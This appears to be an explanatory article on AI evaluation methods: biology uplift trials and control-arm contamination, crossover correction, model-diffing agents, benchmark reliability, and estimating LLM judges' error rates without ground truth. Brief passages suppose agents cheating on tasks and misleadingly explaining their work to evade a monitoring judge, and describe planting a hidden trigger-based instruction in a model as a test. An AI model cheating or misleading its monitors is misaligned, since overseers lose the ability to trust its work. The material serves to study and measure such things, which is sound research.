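A model's score on a biology test is weak evidence of how much the model would help a person in a laboratory. Researchers measure that help directly with uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who do not. The group without AI is the negative control, and keeping its members from using AI is at least as hard as finding a clean baseline model.

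### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit participants, often novices, and randomly assign them to one of two arms. The AI arm may use language models and the rest of the internet, while the control arm may use only the internet, because a novice without AI could still search for instructions. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and researchers measure what the participants achieve, such as whether they complete a laboratory procedure. The difference between the arms measures how much AI helps beyond what people can do with a search engine.

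People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who avoid it. Random assignment balances such differences on average, so researchers can attribute a gap between groups to AI in a trial but not in a survey of users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, defines these trials as measuring the effect of "AI access or use". Access and use can differ, since people with access may ignore the AI and people without access may find a way to use it.

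### How AI gets into the control arm

Control participants who are told not to use AI can still use it by accident, because search engines now answer many queries with an AI-written summary. They can also break the rule on purpose, for example by using AI on their own phones at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such use among the threats to a trial's validity, along with uneven compliance with instructions on how to use AI. Secret use in the control group usually makes AI look less helpful than it is, so it is a bigger worry when a trial finds no effect than when it finds a large one.

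Blocking access to AI during a trial does not remove what participants have already learned from it. Someone who has spent a year asking a chatbot about chemistry keeps that knowledge when assigned to the control arm. Random assignment spreads such people evenly between the arms on average, so the comparison stays fair, but the trial measures only what further access adds. Some researchers train both arms to use AI before the trial starts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, describes this as a way to reduce variation caused by differences in participants' skill with AI.

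### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The five tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff judged the samples without knowing which arm each came from.

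In the laboratory, the researchers strictly limited the control arm's access to AI. Participants went online with devices that the study provided, and firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Participants could read forums but not post on them, and the two arms worked in separate spaces. Outside the sessions, the researchers trusted participants to follow the ban on AI. In an exit survey, 65 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, 4 said they had used it once or occasionally, and 7 did not answer.

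The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the control arm (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher rate.

#### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If 7% of people succeeded without AI and 23% with it, the standard error of the difference would be

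√[(0.07 × 0.93 + 0.23 × 0.77)/76.5] = 5.6 points.

The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 16 percentage points, for the trial to have 80% power. AI would have to more than triple the success rate to produce a difference that large. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 to pass the trial's one-sided test. The researchers calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

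The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This excludes the 21-point rise the researchers planned for and the 15-point rise the forecasters expected. It does not exclude a doubling, because a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% is only 6.6 points. Doubling the number of novices who can do this work would matter for biosecurity, so the result is not good evidence that AI gives no uplift.

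#### Signs of a smaller benefit

| Task | AI arm minus control arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing human cells | +13.6 points | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a virus | +6.3 points | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | +3.8 points | −5.6 to 13.4 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 |

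The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools the tasks and allows for differences between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. Pooling probably pulled this estimate towards the results of the tasks on which the AI arm did better.

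This is suggestive evidence of a modest benefit. But the researchers chose the analysis afterwards, participants chose which available tasks to work on, and they could attempt virus production only after successfully growing cells.

The strongest result for a single task was for growing cells, where 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the control arm succeeded (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the p-value was 0.025, which is above both the 0.0125 required by a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes and the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. Excluding people who attended fewer sessions can also bias the comparison despite random assignment, because AI access can affect who stays. In this trial, 64 people stayed in each arm, which makes serious bias less likely.

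The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. A small early lead can therefore show up at many steps.

One of the trial's senior authors points out in a post for METR that such trials measure the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. In this trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. More practised users might have benefited more, although the participants who used AI most did not succeed noticeably more often at growing cells. The trial also covers only novices working alone, so it gives little evidence about whether AI would help a team of experts design something new.

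The results apply to the models of mid-2025. Participants in the AI arm could also use two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the last weeks of the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so trials like this cannot keep pace with new releases. The post proposes running one about every six months to check whether faster benchmark tests still predict what people can do.

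### Why Z′ is the wrong criterion

An evaluator can rerun the same model, but an uplift trial can't reuse a novice who has already learned to grow cells. Its replicates therefore have to be different people, and people differ widely. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of successfully growing cells. AI access multiplied the odds by about 1.8, so an ordinary difference between people mattered about as much as having AI.

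If each participant's result at growing cells counts as one reading, Z′ is about −20. Even if the AI raised success from 25% to 75%, Z′ would still be about −4. Treating each arm's average as one reading improves Z′, but reaching 0.5 with the observed gap in growing cells would take about 1,800 people per arm. An ordinary significance test would have 80% power to detect that gap with about 200 per arm.

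Z′ suits screening laboratories because they judge a substance from one or a few wells. Uplift trials estimate the average difference across many people, so researchers don't need to tell from one person's result whether that person had AI. The confidence interval for the average difference shows how precise the estimate is.

### A study at the computer and a pilot at Los Alamos

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI on longer coding and design problems, typically one each. Participants had up to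 13 hours for some problems.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The study describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The AI group did better on seven of eight benchmarks. The exception was a virology design problem for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper.

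The study relied mostly on instructions to keep the control group from using AI. Participants in that group had to use a search setting without AI summaries, and the study's platform logged every use of its own models. The researchers can't rule out that people used other chatbots, but most of those doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person, were paid by the hour and gained nothing by scoring well. Secret use would have raised the control group's scores, so it cannot explain why the AI group did better.

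Other weaknesses matter more. The first ten participants alternated between conditions instead of receiving them at random, and something learned from AI on one task could carry over to the next. Ten novices are also a small sample, however many questions they answer. Models working alone often scored higher than the people using them, so a participant could gain a lot by copying the model's answer. Copying an answer is impossible when the task is to keep cells alive. This probably explains much of the contrast with the laboratory trial, where participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The choice of models can't explain the contrast, because both studies used similar ones.

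Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task was to put a gene into bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

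Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.52 for the first attempt. With one success in the control group, the difference would have been significant only if the AI group had five successes out of five. The researchers kept participants apart and watched them work, which makes secret use of AI less likely. But an expert helped anyone who got stuck, and a novice working alone would not have had that help.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
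|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 | 10 |
| Assignment | Random | Alternating for 10, random for 47 | Random |
| Result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy | 3 of 5 at the first attempt |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% accuracy | 1 of 5 |
| Checks on the control arm | Firewalls, separate spaces, exit survey | Instructions, logs of the study's own models | Isolation, observers |

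Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests, so uplift studies should instead describe in detail where AI helps and where it misleads. They made useful observations, such as that an earlier version of ChatGPT with video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But with five people per group, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the AI or from those particular people, so variation between participants is a reason to recruit more of them.

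They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, which leaves room for AI to help. The trial by Hong and colleagues met that condition, but few people in the AI arm completed the core tasks either, which left little to compare. Recording intermediate steps, as both studies did, partly solves this problem.

### Developers who will not work without AI

A control arm can also fail because people refuse to join it. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI on it. Returning developers took 18%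 less time with AI and new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

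Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on a fifth of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks normally take equally long, the true saving is 12%. But if the developer doesn't submit any of that fifth to the experiment, the measured saving will be zero. The comparison is still fair for the submitted tasks, because random assignment happens after submission, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup.

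Some problems arose after assignment. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. People who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR announced in February 2026 that it would change the design, and listed several options. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would lose the realism of their own projects. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce developers' selection of tasks, but METR expects it to make recruitment harder and lower the trial's power. METR also plans to use surveys and records of ordinary work, which need no control arm but lose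 the protection of random assignment.

### Correcting for crossover

Crossover happens when people join a trial but do not follow their assignment. Unlike refusal to take part, it can be corrected under certain assumptions. Suppose 90% of the AI arm and 20% of the control arm use AI, and the AI arm's success rate is 7 points higher. Random assignment gives both arms about the same mix of people:

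| Type of participant | Share of each arm | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Would use AI in either arm | 20% | None |
| Uses AI only if assigned to it | 70% | 0.7 × effect of AI |
| Would not use AI in either arm | 10% | None |

The first and last groups behave the same way in both arms, so the whole gap comes from the 70% whose use depended on the assignment. The effect on them is

(difference in outcomes) / (difference in use) = 7 / (0.90 − 0.20) = 10 points.

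Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. It does not apply to the 20% who would use AI even if assigned to the control group. They may be the keenest and most skilled users, and AI may help them more.

The correction divides both the estimated effect and its standard error by 0.7, so the interval widens in proportion, the z-score stays the same, and the evidence for an effect is no stronger. For a given effect on people who follow their assignment, this much crossover roughly doubles the number of participants a trial needs, because 1/0.7² is about 2.

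Besides random assignment, the calculation requires that assignment affect results only by changing who uses AI. If disappointment at being refused AI lowered the control arm's success rate by 2 points, only 5 points of the 7-point gap would come from AI, and the effect would be about 7 points instead of 10. METR's developer who finished no task without AI is an extreme case of this problem.

Using AI must also give the same benefit in both arms. Suppose AI helps everyone equally when used openly, but secret users in the control arm get only half the benefit. The 20% who would use it in either arm then also contribute to the gap, and the true effect of open use is 7/0.8, or about 9 points. The calculation also assumes that nobody uses AI only because the trial forbids it, and that people in the AI arm do not pass answers to people in the control arm.

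The researchers must also know how many participants used AI, which is hard when they rely on people to admit it. If 40% of the control arm had used it instead of 20%, the same 7-point gap would imply an effect of 14 points.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, crossover was too rare to change the conclusion. At least 75 of the 77 people in the AI arm used the models, and 4 of the 76 in the control arm admitted using AI. Correcting for this raises the upper end of the interval from 6.9 points to about 7.5, or to 8.3 if the seven people in the control arm who gave no answer had all used AI. The researchers instead repeated the analysis without the four admitted users and reached the same conclusions. That approach would be risky with more crossover, because people who seek out forbidden help may differ in other ways.

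The correction becomes unreliable when nearly everyone in both arms uses AI. If 90% of the AI arm and 80% of the control arm used AI, a 10-point effect on those who followed their assignment would produce a gap of only 1 point between the arms. Detecting that gap would take about 100 times as many people as a trial with no crossover. A small error in counting users would also distort the estimate. If 85% of the control arm had actually used AI, the same 1-point gap would imply a 20-point effect.

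## Checking an evaluation without a negative control

If every available model has some of the capability, an evaluator has no clean negative control. A trial has the same problem when nearly everyone uses AI. The evaluator can still check the evaluation in other ways, but each requires an assumption that a clean negative control would make unnecessary.

| Check | What the evaluator has to assume |
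|---|---|
| Compare a model with itself | The errors are the same kind as those between different models |
| Put models in order of size or training | The capability rises along the series |
| Measure the spread across many models | Consistent differences reflect the intended capability |
| Combine two imperfect tests | The tests make unrelated errors, at the same rates in both groups tested |

### Comparing a model with itself

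If an evaluator runs one model twice under two labels, any difference the procedure reports is a false positive. A procedure with a stated error rate of 5% should report a difference in about 5% of such comparisons.

Suppose model A answers its 200 questions twice, and the two runs typically disagree on 20 of them. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of more than about 4.4 points would be significant at the 5% level. In 100 independent pairs of runs, a correct test would produce about five false positives, and any number from 1 to 10 would be consistent with chance.

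*Ask Which, Not How Good* ran a check of this kind by collecting two extra sets of answers from each of 12 systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt. The most common protocol reported a difference between identical systems 2.5% of the time, below the expected 5%. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because the 12 systems provide only 34 distinct pairs.

A technical fault can also make the check pass. In the same study, the software that forwarded requests to the judges cached earlier replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeated requests returned an exact copy. A same-model comparison run through such a cache would find no difference, however noisy the model was.

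The check also misses some errors that matter when the models differ, because the difference between two runs of A on the same questions contains prediction noise but no data noise. For example, if groups of questions share a passage, A and B may differ in the same direction across a whole group, which makes the ordinary standard error too small. Two runs of A differ only by chance on each question, so the ordinary standard error is right for them and the check doesn't reveal the problem.

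#### Agents that look for differences

Same-model comparisons are most useful when nobody can calculate the error rate. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for differences in behaviour between two models. Over at most ten rounds, the agent writes prompts and can request up to five answers to each from both models. It then reports a difference or says it found none. Because it chooses prompts after seeing earlier answers, nobody knows how many comparisons it has made or how strict a Bonferroni correction should be. Giving it the same model twice measures the error rate of the whole search.

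Google DeepMind describes the false positive rate on identical models as low, and expects it would fall substantially if a separate agent checked each finding. Even a low rate matters, because the researchers run the agent 50 times on each pair of models. At 5% per run, 50 runs on identical models would produce at least one false finding 92% of the time. Even if all 50 runs found nothing, the true rate could be as high as 6%. But on pairs of real models, nearly all of the 50 runs reported a difference, far more than such a rate could explain.

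As a positive control, the researchers also tested the agent on known differences. They gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French when the prompt was shorter than 30 words. They inserted the instruction only for prompts that met the condition, so that it couldn't change the model's answers to other prompts. The agent often found the planted difference. In one run, it reported that the model replied in French to English prompts of up to about 175 characters. It was better at identifying the behaviour than at identifying the condition that triggered it.

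The agent did worse with a version of Gemma-2-9b that other researchers had trained to assume its users were female. The agent missed that assumption, but found that the trained version gave shorter answers with less formatting, and spot checks suggested this was true. Training had changed so much else that comparing the trained version with the original was a poor test of whether the agent could find the intended difference.

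### Putting models in order

Evaluators can also use a graded series, such as one family of models in order of size or successive checkpoints from one training run. If the capability rises along the series, the scores should rise too. A short series is weak evidence, because three equally able models would come out in the expected order by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five models.

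*Benchmark²* (Qian and colleagues) tested 11 models from four families, three with three sizes each and one with two. In every family, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose with size. If size made no difference, this would happen about once in 432 times.

They also checked individual questions. An inversion occurs when a larger model fails a question that a smaller one in the same family answers correctly. They convert the share of inversions into a score:

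capability alignment = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

They call a score above 0.6 good and one below 0.4 a sign of serious problems. ARC, a set of science questions, scored 0.87, which corresponds to an inversion rate of about 1%. SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, scored 0.23, which corresponds to an inversion rate of about 12%.

An inversion does not prove that a question is faulty. If B were a larger version of A, the ten questions that only A got right would give an inversion rate of 5% and a score of 0.55, which counts as acceptable. On some of those ten, A could have been lucky or B unlucky. The inversion rate also depends on how hard the test is, because a small model that solves nothing can't cause an inversion. This probably helps explain the high score of 0.85 for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which the weakest model scored 0%.

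Noise can also put checkpoints in the wrong order. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. On hard tests, small models may all score near zero, so their scores can't be used to rank them. When the researchers used the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to predict the ranking of larger models, they ordered only 51% of pairs correctly, which is about what chance would give. Using the probability the models assigned to the text of the correct answer instead raised this to 90%.

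#### Larger models are better at most things

Scores that rise across a series of models can't show which capability the test measures. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They separated the general ability that all the benchmarks share from the part specific to each. General ability rose strongly and consistently with model size, but the only specific part that rose clearly was the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge.

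A test of instruction following could therefore pass the size check just because larger models are better at most things. On IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following, training models to follow instructions affected scores far more than size did. Versions of one model before and after that training would make a better series.

Hardy and colleagues write that the part specific to MuSR, a reasoning test, falls slightly as models grow. If so, even the assumption that larger models are at least as good as smaller ones would fail. But their table of estimates shows a small rise with very low reliability, so the safer conclusion is that size has no clear effect on that part.

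### Measuring the spread across many models

Evaluators who can't rank the models can still check whether a benchmark separates them by more than noise. Heineman and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the relative gap between the best and worst models' scores by the relative variation in one model's scores across its last few checkpoints. Their study covered 30 benchmarks and several hundred models (375 according to the abstract, 465 according to the main text) with 60 million to 32 billion parameters.

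The researchers used the ratio to shorten tests as well as to predict how useful a benchmark is to developers. Sixteen subjects selected from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had a higher ratio than the whole test, and predictions of how larger models would rank were right 2.6 percentage points more often when based on those subjects. The evidence that the ratio can find faulty questions is weaker. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be expected by chance because MMLU has only 57 subjects.

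Qian and colleagues use a discriminability score instead:

(standard deviation of the models' scores / average score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

The study treats a discriminability score above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. For A and B alone, the score is below 0.1. The formula contains no estimate of noise, so the score would be the same with 20 questions or 20,000. The fixed limit of 2 points cannot replace a noise estimate. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points, more than the 2-point limit, yet its discriminability of 0.74 was among the highest in the study.

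Dividing by the average also favours hard tests. Scores on IFBench ran from 11% to 32%, and its discriminability was 0.31. Scores on MATH-500 covered a much wider range, from 49% to 87%, but its discriminability was only 0.16.

#### The generalizability coefficient

When a language model grades the answers, noise also comes from the choice of judge. The generalizability coefficient, which educational researchers developed for examinations with human markers, accounts for this. It is the share of the variation in observed average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

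Eρ² = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

Here σ²_s is the variance between the systems' true averages and σ²_δ is the error variance:

σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

The test has n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeated judgments. The first term comes from some systems doing relatively better on some items, and the second from some judges favouring some systems. The third comes from preferences that a judge shows only on particular items, and the last from variation between repeated judgments. A judge who is equally strict with every system adds nothing to the error, because all the scores fall by the same amount.

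*Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. It combined 14 models with three prompts each to make 42 systems. Nine judges each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which are sets of open-ended requests, and from a fourth set that the study selected because its items separated systems well.

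The study defines its minimum detectable difference as

1.96 × √(2σ²_δ).

This is the smallest observed gap that would be significant. For 80% power, the true gap must be 1.43 times as large. With 30 items and one judge, the study's figure was 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 on MT-Bench, 0.71 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on the selected items. The 1.24 figure is high partly because systems' scores were much further apart on those items.

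#### Why more items stop helping

A judge who favours one system's style will usually favour it on every item, so adding items does not average out the error. This is why the term σ²_sj/n_j in the formula does not contain the number of items. The figures below show how much this matters for MT-Bench. The first two come from the study that published the variances, and the others are rough calculations from those variances.

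| Items | Judges | Smallest significant gap, on a scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.40 |

A second judge on 30 items is worth about as much as an unlimited number of items with one judge.

The coefficient has a matching ceiling. With one judge and unlimited items, it approaches σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj). Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a second copy of another judge that reached the study through a different provider. Leaving these three out raised every ceiling:

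| Items from | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Selected items | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 items and three judgments per answer. MT-Bench's ceiling with six judges is 0.798 before rounding, so a single judge still can't reach 0.8. A benchmark's reliability figure therefore depends on which judges the evaluator would accept.

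Better instructions can improve an evaluation more than extra judges can. MT-Bench has its own marking template, a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some items. Using these in place of the study's general instructions raised the ceiling on matched data from 0.62 to 0.80 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. In a smaller test with 11 systems and four judges, asking judges to choose the better of two answers raised the ceiling to 0.99. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so evaluators have to present every pair in both orders.

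The study then compared its figures with published improvements. The 17 claims it found based on MT-Bench had a median gain of 0.17 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. All 17 gains were below the 0.54 points needed for significance at the benchmark's standard length of 80 items. That threshold applies when the judge is treated as one draw from many possible judges. A developer who claims only that a particular judge prefers the new system can leave out σ²_sj, which lowers the smallest significant gap to roughly 0.25 points, still more than the median claim.

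A same-model comparison would not have revealed this problem, because a judge favours two copies of one system equally and its preference cancels out. The 2.5% rate for identical systems is therefore not evidence that the comparison of different systems is sound.

#### The leaderboard models

Hardy and colleagues divided the variance of leaderboard scores in a similar way. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of it, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. This doesn't affect rankings when every model is run on the same benchmarks. The model's submitter accounted for 9%, its architecture for 4% and its type of training for 2%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these factors and from unexplained variation.

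The share for submitters probably reflects real differences in training data and tuning, so it is noise only when comparing architectures. When the researchers ranked the models by general ability instead of the published average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. They attribute such changes to noise in the leaderboard. Some models may instead have fallen because a ranking by general ability leaves out their real strengths on particular benchmarks.

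All these measures depend on which models the evaluator includes. Adding one very weak model increases the largest gap and can make a benchmark look better even though its questions are the same. *Ask Which, Not How Good* restricted the comparison to ten leading models. This reduced the share of score variance that came from differences between systems to 2.8% on MT-Bench, while the share stayed at 15.7% on Arena-Hard. With one judge, neighbouring systems in the top ten came out in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

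#### Consistent but wrong

A benchmark can separate models consistently and still measure the wrong thing. A judge that rewards null models, which give every request the same reply, would repeatedly rank them above real models. On the three public item sets, longer answers tended to score higher, and length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Adding judges that share such a preference would not remove it.

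The same study compared judges with human experts on SummEval, a set of summaries from 16 systems, and found that the judges' agreement with each other was a poor guide to their agreement with the experts. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. Across all settings, the judges identified 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the experts, who disagreed with one another more than the judges did.

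### Estimating error rates without known negatives

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by giving both to each person sampled from two populations with different rates of the disease.

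The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of each population that has the disease. In each population, people fall into four groups according to their two results. The four counts add up to a known total, so only three are independent, which makes six across the two populations.

#### A worked example

Suppose two language-model judges look for cheating in 2,000 transcripts from each of two agents, and nobody knows which transcripts contain it.

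| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag it | 582 | 153 |
| Only judge 1 flags it | 118 | 97 |
| Only judge 2 flags it | 258 | 207 |
| Neither flags it | 1,042 | 1,543 |

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the shares of transcripts in which each agent cheated. For each judge, let α be the false positive rate, β the false negative rate, and J = 1 − α − β. J is the rate at which the judge flags transcripts with cheating minus the rate at which it flags honest ones. The calculation has four steps.

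1. Judge 1 flags 35% of the first agent's transcripts and 12.5% of the second's, a gap of 0.225. Judge 2 flags 42% and 18%, a gap of 0.24. Each gap equals (θ₁ − θ₂)J for that judge, so their product, 0.054, equals (θ₁ − θ₂)²J₁J₂.
2. If the judges' flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.35 × 0.42, or 14.7%, of the first agent's transcripts. They both flag 29.1%. The excess of 0.144 equals θ₁(1 − θ₁)J₁J₂. For the second agent, the excess is 0.054, which equals θ₂(1 − θ₂)J₁J₂.
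3. Dividing each excess by the product from step 1 removes J₁J₂ and leaves θ₁(1 − θ₁) = 2.67(θ₁ − θ₂)² and θ₂(1 − θ₂) = (θ₁ − θ₂)². The solution is θ₁ = 40% and θ₂ = 10%. The equations also allow 60% and 90%, but then both judges would flag honest work more often than cheating.
4. J₁ is 0.225/0.30 = 0.75, and J₂ is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. A judge's flag rate is α + θJ, which gives judge 1 a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. Both rates are 10% for judge 2.

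If the agents had cheated at the same rate, the gaps in step 1 would be zero and the calculation would fail. If their rates were close but not equal, small errors in the counts would cause large errors in the results.

The method also assumes that each transcript either has the property or lacks it. This assumption suits cheating better than a capability such as mathematical reasoning, which models have to different degrees.

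#### When both tests share a flaw

*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary study, lists two conditions besides different disease rates. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests must be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an animal has the disease, one test's result gives no information about the other's.

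Judges that share training data, instructions or an underlying model can easily break the second condition. Suppose one honest transcript in ten contains a legitimate shortcut that looks like cheating, and both judges treat it exactly like real cheating. The method would then estimate how often agents do something that looks like cheating:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating by first agent | 40% | 46% |
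| Cheating by second agent | 10% | 19% |
| False positive rate, judge 1 | 12.5% | 5% |
| False positive rate, judge 2 | 18% | 10% |

With six unknowns and six independent counts, the estimates fit the counts perfectly and no information remains for testing the assumptions. A third judge would raise the independent counts to 14 but the unknowns to only eight, which could reveal a flaw that two of the judges share. If all three shared it, the fit would again be perfect. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes another design that uses three tests in one population, but it has seven unknowns and seven independent counts, so it can't test independence either.

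Tests can make related errors even if they work in different ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that all tests may detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. Similarly, two judges may both catch blatant cheating and miss subtle cases.

A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. The same is true in the example, where taking judge 2's flags as the truth would put cheating at 47% and 25%, further from the true rates than the method's 46% and 19%.

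AI evaluations can also break the condition of equal error rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so evaluators can't generally apply rates measured on one agent to another. The same judge may miss more cheating by an agent that explains its work misleadingly. The paper proposes correcting scores only where earlier checks cover the agent being evaluated, and reporting a range otherwise. It does not test this on real agents with live judges.

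#### Applications to AI

Few researchers have applied the method to AI. In *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, Slote and Lee (2024) tried it on ordinary classification programs, using two datasets with known answers so they could check the estimates. One describes breast tumours, and the other is census data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each dataset, they trained two programs on different columns to make the programs' errors less related.

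| Data | Program | False positive rate, estimated and true | False negative rate, estimated and true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Random forest | 4.4%, 3.1% | 31.0%, 21.1% |
| Tumours | Support vector classifier | 10.1%, 13.2% | 45.3%, 45.1% |
| Income | Logistic regression | 0.8%, 5.8% | 39.2%, 55.4% |
| Income | Random forest | 1.0%, 9.4% | 20.7%, 47.7% |

The tumour estimates are useful, although the method put the share of malignant tumours in one group at 82% when the true share was 64%. For income, all four estimated error rates were too low, which made both programs look far more accurate than they were. Slote and Lee suggest that more iterations, better assumptions about the distributions and better-trained programs would improve the results. But the low error rates make it plausible that the two programs' errors were related, and more iterations would not fix that. A person whose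 income is unusual for their education and job could mislead both programs, even though the programs use different columns. The programs may also have had different error rates for women and men, the two populations in the test.

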